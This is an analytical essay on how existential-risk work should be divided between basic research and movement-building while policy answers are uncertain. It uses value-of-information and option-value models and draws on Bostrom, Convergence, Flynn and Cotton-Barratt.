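# Basic research or movement-building: how to divide existential-risk work while the policy answers are unknown

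## The question and its terms

Existential-risk reduction is work meant to prevent human extinction, or any other event that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. The people who do and fund this work have limited labour and money, and they disagree about how to divide them between research and movement-building. Research investigates which risks are large and what, if anything, would lower them. Movement-building recruits workers and gathers donations and political support. The choice is hardest while nobody knows which policies would help. A campaign that starts early may press governments for something useless or harmful. But a group that waits for firm answers may find that nobody is ready to act on them, because supporters, trained specialists and political contacts take years to gather.

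The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines it as a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently ruin most of what that life could have become. Bostrom distinguishes four classes of outcome: humanity might go extinct, survive without ever reaching technological maturity, reach it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good condition and then ruin its prospects. By this definition, a nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

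Bostrom judged that natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes account for little of the existential risk over a century, since humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. He thought most of the risk comes from human activity, especially future technologies such as advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. People who had examined the matter by 2013 typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent. He warned that these figures rely heavily on subjective judgment.

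People argue closely over how to divide the effort because the stakes are so large. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives about a century, that makes 10^16 future lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) is then worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives in expectation. This calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that future lives count as much as present ones, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. On the same assumptions, a well-meant measure that raises the risk by 10^-8 loses 10^8 lives in expectation.

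### Five kinds of work

Writers on the subject use the same few words in different ways. The following senses keep the main activities apart.

- **Basic research** is work on questions whose answers decide what people should aim at or demand: which risks matter, what reduces them, and whether a proposed measure helps or harms. Estimating how likely civilisation would be to recover after a collapse is an example.
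- **Policy research** turns an agreed aim into measures specific enough to adopt. Once people agree that nobody should be able to order the genes of a deadly virus by post, a policy researcher works out which DNA-synthesis companies must screen their orders, and against which list.
- **Movement-building** means recruiting, persuading and organising people who will give labour, money or political support to a cause, for instance by running local groups that hold talks and sign up donors.
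- **Field-building** is the part of movement-building that recruits and trains researchers and other specialists. A paid fellowship in which young biologists learn to assess pandemic risks belongs here.
- **Advocacy** presses decision-makers or the public for a particular measure. Visiting legislators to ask for their votes on a bill that makes DNA screening compulsory is advocacy.

Basic research in this sense can concern practical matters, such as the hard question of whether people should try to halt a technology. Bostrom (2013) argued in his *Existential Risks FAQ* that even a great effort to halt technological progress in general would probably fail, and that the resulting disruption and conflict could easily raise the total risk. But he thought it sensible to stop or delay particular technologies, such as biological weapons. A lawyer who drafts a moratorium is doing policy research,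 and the draft has value only if the moratorium would help.

Movement-building also differs from advocacy. A group can spend years recruiting people around a general concern without asking a legislature for anything, but advocacy needs a demand, which someone must first work out. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, uses "advocacy" differently, to mean improving people's inclination towards a movement, and uses "publicity" to mean making the movement more widely known. "Improving inclination" is a clearer name for what he calls advocacy, because a person can come to like a movement without pressing anyone for a policy.

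### Bostrom's case for research and for awareness

Version 1.2 of the *Existential Risks FAQ* briefly answers the question of what anyone should do about existential risk, and both sides of the dispute can start from that answer. Bostrom began by saying that scholars had barely studied existential risks and so knew little about how big the various risks are, what drives them, how they affect one another, how to reduce them most cheaply, or even how best to research them.

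Bostrom then considers two projects that could start immediately. Funding the search for large asteroids would probably cut the asteroid risk by a modest fraction, but asteroids pose only a small existential risk over a century, so this is unlikely to be the best use of money. A somewhat better project might be a refuge deep underground, with supplies for a decade or more and a permanently quarantined population that could emerge after a catastrophe and farm. He offers both only as illustrations. More targeted ideas exist that would probably do far more per dollar, and people could develop others. This leads to his main conclusion, that research into existential risk and possible countermeasures is "a strong candidate for being the currently most cost-effective way" to reduce that risk.

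He then extends the claim to actions that contribute indirectly to more high-quality analysis and to a capacity to act on its results later, which "could also be extremely cost-effective". His examples are donating to existential-risk research, supporting organisations and networks that raise funds for existential-risk work, and promoting wider awareness of the topic.

People who want the next dollar to go to research can cite Bostrom's conclusion about research, but those who favour a movement can cite his sentence on awareness a few lines below. He does not rank the two. His wording leans towards research, since he names only research as a candidate for the top place, but he hedges both claims. His reason for valuing awareness matters more than his wording. He values it for the research and the later capacity to act that it may bring about, so its value depends on what people eventually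 learn. His examples do not include pressing a government for a specific measure. The passage therefore supports movement-building, most directly field-building, but gives little support to advocacy in the strict sense.

He also distinguishes between kinds of publicity. Elsewhere in the FAQ he calls blustering doomsayers harmful, partly because they make sensible efforts look silly by association. He asks ordinary readers to help by translating papers, citing relevant work, and covering the topic sensibly in the media.

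The passage is weak evidence. Bostrom infers the value of research from how little anyone knew in 2013, without measuring what either research or awareness-raising had achieved per dollar. He also ran a research institute, and the same document invites donations to it. The inference is still reasonable for a neglected subject, and the word "currently" limits it to the state of knowledge at the time.

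His longer paper of the same year gives a fuller reason why both kinds of work might be necessary. Bostrom argued there that a lack of understanding and a lack of motivation both hold back the reduction of existential risk. Safety from existential catastrophe is a public good because everyone enjoys it whether or not they helped provide it, so each country has reason to leave that work to others. Most of the beneficiaries are not yet born and cannot contribute. Even a world government would capture only a small part of the benefit. Research can improve understanding, but it does much less to change the behavior of a government that understands the danger and would rather someone else dealt with it.

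### From values to implementation

"Research" can mean anything from moral philosophy to the wording of a treaty, and the case for doing more of it depends on the kind of research. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing for Convergence, an organisation that researches existential-risk strategy, divided the work into four levels, each guided by the one above.

Values research is at the top and is about what people should care about. A typical existential-risk question here is how much weight to give to people who do not yet exist. The answer leads to a high-level goal. Someone who gives the long-term future great weight may aim to minimise existential risk, while someone with different values might try to minimise the suffering of farm animals.

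Strategy research is the study of how best to reach a given goal. The question might be how to divide resources among engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence and nuclear war, given how large each risk is and how soon it may arrive. The result is a plan made up of smaller goals.

Tactics research studies how to achieve one of those smaller goals. If the plan includes easing the competition to build human-level AI, a tactical question is how to encourage the American and Chinese governments to trust each other and cooperate on AI development.

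Implementation is the lowest level, where people carry out the plan. The remaining questions are ones any organiser faces, such as which officials to approach first and who should speak to them.

The rungs overlap, as Rozendal and colleagues acknowledge, but their order matters in practice because people who skip strategy still act on one, without having examined it. Their example of such an unexamined model is "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that." They argue that such models are often wrong in a young field, because nobody has thought hard about them or tested them against results. People also need strategy to make use of facts. Someone who learns of an improved method for writing genes can't tell what to do about it without some picture of how gene writing affects the risks and what responses are possible.

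Basic research therefore covers the top two rungs and the factual inquiry that supports them. It also includes tactics when we don't know whether a measure would help or harm. Policy research is mostly tactics, while movement-building and advocacy belong to implementation.

Knowledge also travels up the ladder. The ladder grew out of an earlier scheme in Remmelt's *The Values-to-Actions Decision Chain*, which follows an imaginary ethics professor from his views on the nature of morality, through founding a charity, to moving his vocal cords as he gives a talk. Remmelt stressed that people doing the concrete work must send information back up, or the priorities set above them will drift away from reality. Rozendal agreed, in the discussion under the ladder article, that the process is highly iterative, and said that he and his co-authors had drawn it as one-way for clarity. This complicates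 any plan to do the research first and act afterwards. People who meet policymakers, for example, will find out sooner than researchers at their desks how receptive policymakers are to talk of existential risk.

### The next unit of effort

The ladder is meant to guide where additional effort should go, and it does not require everyone to finish one rung before anyone starts on the next. Under this model, many people should stay where they are. A moral philosopher who has spent a career on population ethics, for example, may do more good by continuing than by retraining. Even where strategy research is the best use of most new resources, the model calls for putting some into tactics and a little into implementation, so that people are ready to act when a strategic answer comes. Which rung deserves the most new effort changes as a field learns more.

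Thinking at the margin, a term from economics, means asking what one more unit would change, given everything that others already do. Bostrom explained the idea to the economics correspondent Solman in the interview *How do we invest in the future of humanity?* (2017). Nuclear war is an enormous danger, but large states with strong incentives control the weapons, and many people have worked on the problem for decades, so one more member of a disarmament campaign will probably make only a small difference. One more person, or another million dollars of research funding, might make a larger proportional difference to a danger that few people have studied. A person deciding what to do therefore needs to know both the size of a problem and the effect of one more contribution to it.

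The same reasoning applies to the choice between basic research and movement-building. *V*(*r*, *m*) is the expected reduction in existential risk, including later effects, when people put *r* units of effort into research and *m* into a movement. The next unit should go to research if ∂*V*/∂*r* is greater than ∂*V*/∂*m*, meaning that a little more research would reduce the risk more than a little more movement-building would. If the two are equal, moving a little effort from one to the other gains nothing. This comparison doesn't measure which side has achieved more in total. Research may have supplied almost everything known about engineered pandemics, and the fiftieth researcher may still add less than the first person to explain the findings to a health ministry. But if fifty campaigners are pressing for a measure that nobody has checked, one person checking it could be worth more than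 the fifty-first campaigner.

None of the prominent writers on this question wants all the effort to go to either research or movement-building. Cotton-Barratt, who writes about how movements grow, treats it as obvious that movement-building cannot always be better than direct work, and thinks the hard part is comparing the two. Recent arguments for advocacy, which come mainly from people working on AI risk, also leave room for both. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe estimated that three researchers work on American AI governance for every advocate, and called the ratio backwards. The headcount alone cannot show this, because the best ratio is not necessarily one to one. His case also depends on the claim that AI developers' bad incentives are already understood well enough, and that changing them now takes political effort. *The current bottleneck is political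 will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues that "an additional unit of effort" does more good through advocacy and engagement. He says he does not want to stop research, and recommends more of it on questions that are really open, such as whether digital minds can be sentient. He also acknowledges that he has an interest in the matter, because his organisation does the kind of work he wants to see expanded.

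Money is easier to move between research and movement-building than people are. A donor can quickly redirect a grant from a research institute to a campaign, but a good mathematician may be a poor lobbyist. Bostrom advised most people to give money because it lets each task go to someone suited to it. A funder can therefore compare the value of the two kinds of work without considering their own abilities, which may decide the question for someone choosing a career.

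Field-building fits neither side of the comparison. Its practitioners advertise, persuade, select and organise, as movement-builders do, but the result is mostly research. Rozendal and colleagues list building up research capacity under implementation, next to changing the opinions of key stakeholders, although the people recruited may spend their careers on strategy. Field-building also fits Bostrom's phrase about actions that contribute indirectly to more analysis. Anyone who compares "research" with "movement-building" has to say where fellowships and training courses belong, because that choice can change which side looks better.

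Field-building also takes up researchers' time well before it produces benefits. An experienced researcher who spends a year teaching five students gives up a year of findings in the hope of more later. The field gains only if enough of the students stay and have time to work before the risk materializes. Field-builders must also guess which specialists the field will need, which is partly a question for basic research. Rozendal and colleagues list trying to build a capable and reputable research field rapidly, along with raising the alarm without nuance, among the short-term actions that often have serious drawbacks or cause harm in the long run.

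## Why unanswered questions lower the value of advocacy

Advocating for a measure is worth doing only if the measure would help. While nobody knows whether it would, the case for doing research first depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before choosing instead of choosing now.

### The basic calculation

Suppose that a group could get a measure adopted. With probability *p* the measure lowers existential risk, and its adoption is worth *G*. Otherwise it raises the risk, and its adoption costs *H*. Campaigning at once has an expected value of

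*pG* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

The group could instead find out first whether the measure helps or harms. If it harms, they drop it and lose nothing. If it helps, they campaign for it, provided that they still can. Let *q* be the chance that the opportunity closes during the research, perhaps because the legislature loses interest. Research first is then worth

*pG*(1 − *q*).

Research first is better when (1 − *p*)*H* is greater than *qpG*, which means that the expected harm avoided exceeds the expected benefit lost through delay. Rearranged, the condition is

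*q* < (1 − *p*)*H* / (*pG*).

Let *G* and *H* both be 10. A group that is 60 per cent confident in its measure gets 6 − 4 = 2 from campaigning now and 6(1 − *q*) from doing research first, so it should do the research first unless *q*, the chance of losing the opportunity, is above 2/3. At 90 per cent confidence, it gets 9 − 1 = 8 from campaigning now and 9(1 − *q*) from doing research first. The threshold falls to 1/9, so even a 12 per cent chance of losing the opportunity makes campaigning now the better choice.

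If a measure would do as much harm if it is wrong as good if it is right, and the group is less than 50% confident that it is right, campaigning for it now has a negative expected value. The group should then do nothing to promote the measure until it learns more, even if the opportunity may close soon.

The threshold also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If *H* is 30 instead of 10, the group that is 90 per cent confident has a threshold of 1/3. If the measure would at worst achieve nothing, *H* is zero and waiting saves only the labour of a useless campaign. So two people who agree on how likely a measure is to work can still disagree about when to campaign, if only one of them expects a failure to be dangerous rather than just wasteful.

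Research also takes resources. Even when delay carries no risk, knowing the answer for certain is worth at most (1 − *p*)*H* to a group that would otherwise campaign, which is 4 units at 60 per cent confidence and 1 unit at 90 per cent.

People have to guess all of these quantities. Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a long list of unsettled strategic questions, includes which windows of opportunity might exist and when they might open and close, so the value of *q* is itself a matter for research.

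### Doubt about the sign

Most campaigners feel more than 60 per cent sure that their measure would help. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave a reason to doubt such confidence when he wrote that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign". A parameter might be the speed of progress in computer hardware, and its sign is positive if faster progress would be good. Bostrom concluded that this uncertainty gives strategic analysis an especially high expected value. He was writing about AI, but Rozendal and colleagues quote the passage and apply it to existential risks in general.

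A talk from the same year shows how the sign can flip. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, defined a crucial consideration as one that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts, as opposed to making a small correction. His main example was whether to fund nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules:

- It could bring better medicine and clean energy, so we should fund it.
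- It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so we should not.
- Somebody will develop it anyway, and responsible people had better get there first, so we should.
- Responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare, so we should not.
- Serious preparation will begin only when a large project does, and a project that starts early takes longer to finish, so we should fund it at once.
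- Superintelligent machines could remove the dangers of nanotechnology if they came first, so we should oppose the funding.
- Opposing it would antagonise the scientists whose cooperation we need, so we should work with them instead.

Bostrom saw no clear reason to think the sequence ended there. An advocate who had stopped at almost any step would have pushed for something that the next step gave a reason to oppose.

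He gave other examples where common sense seems to settle the matter. He found it very hard to tell whether economic growth is good or bad on balance. Preventing medium-sized catastrophes looked good to him, but such catastrophes might also prompt safeguards against larger ones. Even a secretary who sets up a mailing list for a computer science department might make the world worse in expectation, if the main effect is to bring advanced AI a little sooner.

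These examples show that the sign can change, but not how often it changes for the measures that advocates actually propose. Each step in the nanotechnology sequence is a plausible argument with no evidence about its weight. Bostrom also advised people who meet a surprising new argument to change their estimates by less than it seems to justify, since more such arguments will probably follow. He thought such reversals are most common for people who try to do the most good over billions of years, because nobody has much experience of that, whereas someone pursuing an ordinary life can draw on the experience of billions of others. The doubt is probably greatest for measures that work by changing the speed of a technology or the rivalry between states, and smaller for those that directly block a known route to catastrophe.

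### When research does not settle the question

The simple model assumes that research always produces an answer. Max Daniel doubted this in the discussion of the article by Rozendal and colleagues. He thought that many more crucial considerations exist, but that researchers had almost exhausted the ones they could reliably find through this kind of work. Kristoffersson, a co-author of the article, was more hopeful. Daniel replied that their predictions differed, and that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years. He added that he was mostly stating his view, not arguing for it.

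The article's evidence for optimism is that earlier research greatly changed priorities, for instance when researchers realised that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. That is a good record, but those discoveries were about which risks matter, so they give less reason to expect that researchers can settle whether a particular treaty or regulation would help.

The model can include this doubt. Let *s* be the chance that the research gives a firm answer. If it doesn't, the group is left with its original belief and can still campaign, as long as the opportunity remains. Research first is then worth

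(1 − *q*)[*pG* − (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)*H*].

With *G* = *H* = 10, research first wins if the chance of losing the opportunity is below these values:

| Confidence that the measure helps | Research always settles it | Research settles it half the time | Research settles it a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 75% | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| 90% | 1/9 | 1/17 | 1/33 |

If Daniel is right, the case for waiting is weaker but does not disappear. A group that is only 60 per cent confident should still accept a 30 per cent risk of missing its chance in return for a 25 per cent probability of a firm answer, while a group that is 90 per cent confident should accept almost no risk.

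Research can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether the measure helps or harms. If a group that was 60 per cent confident in the measure gets an unfavourable result, its confidence should fall to about 27 per cent and it should drop the campaign. A group that was 90 per cent confident should still be about 69 per cent confident after the same result, and should campaign anyway. The study was therefore worth nothing to the second group, even if it was free and caused no delay. When the stakes on both sides are equal, a study can change a sensible decision only if it is more reliable than the confidence people already have.

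Research also carries risks. Rozendal and colleagues warn that mapping possible catastrophes may give ideas to malicious or careless readers. They also point out that researchers could exaggerate how uncertain everything is, which would make careful people hold back and let careless ones take the lead.

### Measures that are hard to undo

Economists have studied a similar choice, whether to build on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is a standard source for option value, the extra value of an action that keeps a later choice open. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the 1974 argument in a two-period model.

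A planner must decide in the first period whether to build on a piece of land. Building is permanent. At the start of the second period the planner learns what building and preservation are really worth, and if the land is still wild they can choose again. Write *B*₁ for the benefit in the first period and *B*₂ for the benefit in the second, with 1 for building and 0 for preservation. The expected values are

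*V*(build now) = *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1)]

*V*(wait) = *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0), *B*₂(1)}].

A planner who ignored the chance to learn would replace the last term with max{E[*B*₂(0)], E[*B*₂(1)]}, the better of the two averages. The average of the better outcome is always at least as high, so ignoring the chance to learn can only undervalue waiting, by an amount called the option value.

For example, suppose that in the second period building is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while wild land is worth nothing. A planner who ignores learning values the second period at 2. A planner who expects to learn first values it at 6, because they will build only if building is worth 10. The option value is 4, the same as (1 − *p*)*H* in the advocacy model, and building now makes sense only if it gains more than 4 in the first period. This is true even if the planner doesn't dislike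 risk. Fisher also explains that postponement has value only because the planner learns something by waiting and can still use it to choose.

Laws and international rivalries can be similarly hard to reverse. Flynn (2017), in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, observed that it is difficult to pass the exact opposite of a law that people recently lobbied for and passed, and that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop.

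There is little reason to wait if a measure is easy to repeal, because a government can adopt it now, let researchers study it, and repeal it if it proves harmful. If the harm done before repeal is 1 instead of 10, the threshold at 60 per cent confidence drops from 2/3 to 1/15. This holds only if somebody would notice the harm and the government would act on it, which is far from certain when the harm is a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe that has not happened.

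The land example doesn't fully carry over to advocacy, because wild land is still there in the second period if nobody builds on it, whereas a chance to pass a law may disappear. Extinction is also more permanent than any law. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* models a similar conflict over pollution, where the sunk cost of a policy favours acting later or doing less, and permanent environmental damage favours acting sooner or doing more. Whether irreversibility favours waiting therefore depends on which of the two losses would be larger and harder to reverse.

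Advocates can also ask for only part of the policy they want. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about option value need modification when a planner can choose how much to develop, rather than only all or nothing. Advocates might similarly ask for a trial in one agency, or for a law that expires after three years unless the legislature renews it. Such requests give up some of the benefit but leave more room to correct a mistake.

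### Flynn's case for waiting, and the replies

Flynn made the most direct case for putting research before advocacy in AI policy. He had spent over a year as the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute and was managing its AI strategy programme, though he was writing in a personal capacity. He argued that the main obstacle was a shortage of what he called disentanglement research, which takes a vague problem whose central concepts are unclear and separates it into questions that other people can study. One example was working out the plausible paths of AI development and how their policy implications differ. Flynn thought few people could do this work and that it was hard to tell in advance who they were, but he expected each success to create work for dozens or hundreds of other researchers and people in policy.

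Until then, he thought, work to put AI policy into practice was mostly stalled. He found no clear answer to whether there should be a national AI laboratory, whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, or whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents. He had also heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and drawing wide attention to the dangers of AI might be harmful. He said his colleagues widely agreed that they should not propose concrete policies too early, apart from a few safe ones.

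Flynn has since marked the essay "No longer endorsed". The label includes no explanation, so we can't tell from it which part he rejects. The essay still shows how someone close to the work saw it in 2017, but it isn't evidence of what he thinks now.

In 2017, Flynn advised people without a talent for disentanglement to build skills and seek influential positions, especially in the American federal government, because the period in which a large mobilisation could succeed might be short. His argument counted against advocacy for specific measures but supported preparing people to act later.

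One reader, who claimed to have an inside view of policymaking, replied that delay could do as much harm as a mediocre recommendation. Governments were becoming interested in AI, and if strategists stayed silent, people who cared less about rigour or human welfare would fill the gap and gain influence that would help them later. The reader added that early movers can shape how policymakers think about a subject, for instance by introducing AI as a safety issue before others present it as a source of military advantage.

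This objection is to the basic calculation's assumption that the result of waiting is zero whenever the group decides not to campaign. Suppose that while the group does its research, there is a 30 per cent chance that others push through a bad policy with a value of −10, and that the group could have prevented this by campaigning. Waiting then has an expected loss of 3. At 60 per cent confidence, the threshold for *q* falls from 2/3 to 1/6. The objection is serious if the group's early campaign would displace something worse. It is weaker if the bad policy would pass anyway, or if the group could oppose it without demanding an untested measure of its own.

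Rozendal and colleagues accept a version of this point. When others may be about to do something hard to reverse, such as adopting a national AI policy prematurely, they suggest first trying to persuade decision-makers to hold back. If that fails, it may be right to step in and limit the damage, even though everyone would have been better off if nobody had moved early. They think only some people will find good opportunities for this.

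### Learning by acting

A group may learn more from trying something than from another year of study. People who replied to Flynn suggested starting with small steps and using the results to improve the next ones, since some opportunities might last only one to five years and the disentangling might never finish. The reader who warned against delay argued that people should make reversible mistakes early, because the same mistakes would probably have worse consequences later. That reader added that we may not know which actions are reversible, and proposed researching this.

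Rozendal and colleagues accepted that people learn from dealing with policymakers, but expected the risks of acting to offset some of that gain under strategic uncertainty, when people don't know which actions help, do nothing or do harm. Approaching the wrong officials, or approaching the right ones badly, could make governments less willing to take existential risk seriously. They warned that uninformed action may backfire catastrophically in ways that are hard to predict or reverse. As a compromise, they suggested concentrating current AI policy work on near- and medium-term issues, where people can still learn something with much less risk of long-term harm.

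Rozendal later said the article should have described the danger as "affecting" or "changing" the environment rather than "interacting" with it. Being part of an institution and observing it from the inside seemed valuable to him and not very risky, as long as the person didn't try to make big changes.

This correction answers much of another objection to Flynn. A reader with experience of the medical establishment thought that if ten clever outsiders produced a tidy set of hypotheses about how it works, an experienced insider could refute them in minutes. If AI strategy depends on how governments and companies behave, it may need people with years of experience inside them more than people who are good at abstract analysis. That is a reason to take jobs in institutions early, perhaps on less important matters, but not yet a reason to campaign for a particular law.

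How much people learn by acting also depends on the feedback they get. Rozendal compared existential-risk organisations with companies, which can see from their profits whether a strategy is working. Campaigners quickly learn about politics, such as which arguments persuade a minister, but get almost no feedback on whether their law has reduced the chance of extinction. A campaign can succeed by every visible measure and still have increased the risk.

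### Measures that are good under every answer

Some measures may be worth adopting whatever researchers later discover. In the model, these have a *p* close to 1 or an *H* close to zero, so there is little reason to wait.

In *Call to vigilance* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. He said that a writer would normally end with a call to action, but that too many questions remained open about which actions would help and which would harm. He advised readers to take whatever robustly good actions they could, and otherwise to prepare to act later by learning about AI and relevant areas of policy, moving their careers in a useful direction and getting to know others with the same concerns.

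In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance that developers would build transformative AI (AI that changes the world profoundly) at more than 10 per cent by 2036 and about 50 per cent by 2060. On these figures, if its arrival were the only thing that could close an opportunity, *q* for fifteen years of research would be a little above 0.1. That is close to the threshold for a group that is 90 per cent confident, and well below it for a group that is 60 per cent confident. If transformative AI were expected sooner, *q* would be higher.

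Measures that are both safe and specific are hard to find. Flynn could name only three or perhaps four robust recommendations to governments: fund safety research, commit to the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, set up joint international research projects in neutral countries. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who commented on the draft, doubted that detailed proposals would be robust. He agreed that arms races are probably bad, but there are many ways to avoid one and nobody yet knew which was best. A large international project might leak information or make the issue more political. Governments could instead subsidise existing developers that opened themselves to inspection, but that would have different drawbacks.

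Bostrom had described the same trade-off in more general terms. He was looking for goals that could serve as signposts, meaning that we can easily tell whether an action moves us towards them and have strong reasons to think they are good. "Maximise expected value" is certainly a good goal, but it is useless as a guide. We can easily check whether an action increases the number of people in a room, but we may have no idea whether that is desirable. "Avoid an arms race" is closer to the first example than advocates would like, since they need to ask a legislature for something definite. When they add the details, doubt about whether the policy would do good or harm often returns.

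In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommends projects that are good across many scenarios and moral views, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 29*. A participant in the group objected that this preference for robustness looks like an aversion to ambiguity, which is usually a mistake. If a safe measure and a risky one have the same expected value, someone who wants to do the most good should be indifferent between them. But the participant suggested that robustness might still be worth favouring because people tend to overestimate the benefits of their plans and underestimate the harms.

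That defence is plausible, and even a small error in the probability estimate is enough to make it matter. With *G* = *H* = 10, a risky measure at 60 per cent confidence has an expected value of 2. If the true probability is 50 per cent, its value is zero, while a safe measure worth 2 keeps its value. Even without bias, a group has a reason to start with the safe measure, because it can still adopt the risky one later, when it knows more.

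Bostrom's examples of robust work, much the same as in his FAQ, were strategic analysis and building a capacity to respond to what people learn. In his talk he also listed faster and better growth of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, as something that looked robustly good. So although he did more than any other writer to stress how often it is unclear whether an action helps or harms, he was fairly confident that at least one kind of movement-building helps. He gave little argument for this in the talk, and called his whole list very tentative.

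### When nobody acts on the findings

In the calculation so far, a group that learns the answer can still get the measure adopted unless the opportunity has closed. In practice, the group may have no allies, or policymakers may ignore it. Rozendal and colleagues grant that information is valuable only if it eventually affects the world. They think there may already be enough useful strategic knowledge but too few people willing and able to act on it. In that case, they say, it would be better to spend resources lobbying influential people or giving more influence to people likely to make good decisions.

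Let *u* be the chance that the findings lead to action while the opportunity is still open. Doing research first is then worth *upG*(1 − *q*). For a group that is 60 per cent confident and could get its measure adopted today, research first is better only if *u* is above 1/3, even if the opportunity is certain to stay open. At 90 per cent confidence, *u* must be above 8/9. A group with a ready audience today and no assurance of one later therefore has a reason to act early. This reason does not apply if the group has no audience today either, because a campaign now would also fail.

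Rozendal and colleagues thought it was hard to estimate how likely findings are to influence anyone. They noted that building influence and coalitions may take decades. Strategy research can also take a long time, so people who wait for its results before looking for allies may face one long delay after another.

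## How a movement can multiply later research

A movement takes years to build, which is a reason to start while the policy questions are still open. People who join now can later do research, give money and provide access to officials, focusing on whichever question matters most by then. So even someone who only wants more research may do better to recruit first.

The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project. He thought that political influence, supporters and money stay useful when priorities change, because people can apply them to whatever work turns out to be needed. Years of specialist work on one danger lose much of their value if another danger proves larger. This flexibility has limits, since someone who joined to prevent engineered pandemics may not want to switch causes if research suggests that nuclear war is the greater risk.

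### A year of recruiting or a year of research

Suppose that one person spends a year recruiting and brings in three people. A third of them become researchers, each researcher stays for five years, and half would have joined anyway. The year of recruiting then returns

3 × 1/3 × 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 researcher-years.

If the recruiter had spent the year on research, the field would have gained one researcher-year. If only one recruit in ten becomes a researcher, recruiting yields 3 × 1/10 × 5 × 1/2 = 0.75 researcher-years, and research would have been the better use of the year. The two choices are equal when 2 recruits in 15, or about 13 per cent, become researchers.

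The share of recruits who would have joined anyway matters just as much, and is harder to observe. If it is 80 per cent instead of half, the return in the first case falls from 2.5 to 1, although the recruiter sees the same three newcomers. The return also falls to 1 if the findings must be ready three years after the recruits arrive and each researcher spends the first year learning, which leaves only two useful years.

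The calculation leaves out what the other two recruits contribute, such as donations or contacts in government, which would raise the return. It also assumes that the recruiter would have been an average researcher. A recruiter who would have done the work of three average researchers gives up three researcher-years to gain 2.5.

### Awareness and inclination

A recruit may also bring in others, so part of their value is their effect on the movement's growth. Cotton-Barratt built his 2015 model to estimate this effect. It rates each person on awareness, which is how much they know about the movement, and inclination, which is how favourable they are towards it or would be if they knew more. The movement consists of the people who are high on both.

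Most people start out knowing nothing about a movement. As they learn more, they may come to favour it slightly more or slightly less. Knowledgeable supporters spread awareness and make others more favourable, while knowledgeable opponents make others less so. Cotton-Barratt thought a small group with no opposition might influence policy more than a larger group with vocal opponents.

He described four ways in which growth can end:

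- Saturation: the movement becomes large enough to do all the useful work, and people drift away because nobody needs more of them. Fundraising for a specific project is an example.
- Collapse: people turn against the movement, or lose their enthusiasm and stop recruiting. His example is Marxism.
- Controversy: almost everyone knows about the movement, some support it and many do not, as with abortion.
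- Acceptance: almost everyone knows about it and agrees, as with removing lead from consumer products.

Under saturation and acceptance, the movement has a natural final size, and more recruiting only gets it there sooner. Let *N* be its present size, *N*\* its final size and *g* the number of people who join each day. One extra recruit moves the whole growth curve forward by 1/*g* days. The movement in effect skips that much time at its present size and gains the same time at its final size, so the extra work is

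(*N*\* − *N*) / *g* person-days.

Cotton-Barratt's example is a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Each extra recruit is worth 90,000/10 = 9,000 days, or about 25 years of work. If the final size is only 20,000, a recruit is worth about 2.5 years, and if it is 10 million, about 2,500 years. The value of recruiting therefore depends mostly on a forecast of how large the movement will become.

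These figures apply only if the recruiter also replenishes the pool of people close to joining. Getting ten near-members to fill in a form does not do that, and Cotton-Barratt would discount such a gain by up to a factor of ten. He also assumed that existing members drive growth. If political events or a new technology drive it instead, an extra member today has a much smaller long-term effect.

Where there is controversy, people's actions may change a movement's final size. Cotton-Barratt imagined a movement of 10,000 that gains 10 people a day and is heading for a million. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 people but permanently put off 1 per cent of those who might join. It would bring growth forward by 30 days, which is worth about 81,000 person-years, but leave the movement 10,000 people smaller at full size. After about eight years at that size the loss would exceed the gain,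 and after twenty it would reach 200,000 person-years. Judging the stunt by the movement's present size would hide most of this loss, because 1 per cent of 10,000 is only 100 people.

Raising the ceiling on a movement's size produces extra work every year for as long as the higher ceiling lasts, whereas reaching a fixed ceiling sooner produces only a single block of extra work. A small change in people's inclination towards the movement can also change the ceiling a lot. Cotton-Barratt supposed that inclination follows a normal distribution in a population of a billion, and that only people at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average join, which makes 72,000 members. If the threshold fell to 3.7, another 35,000 would join, an increase of almost half. The increase is this large because the movement appeals to so few people; lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.9 standard deviations would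 add only about 26 per cent.

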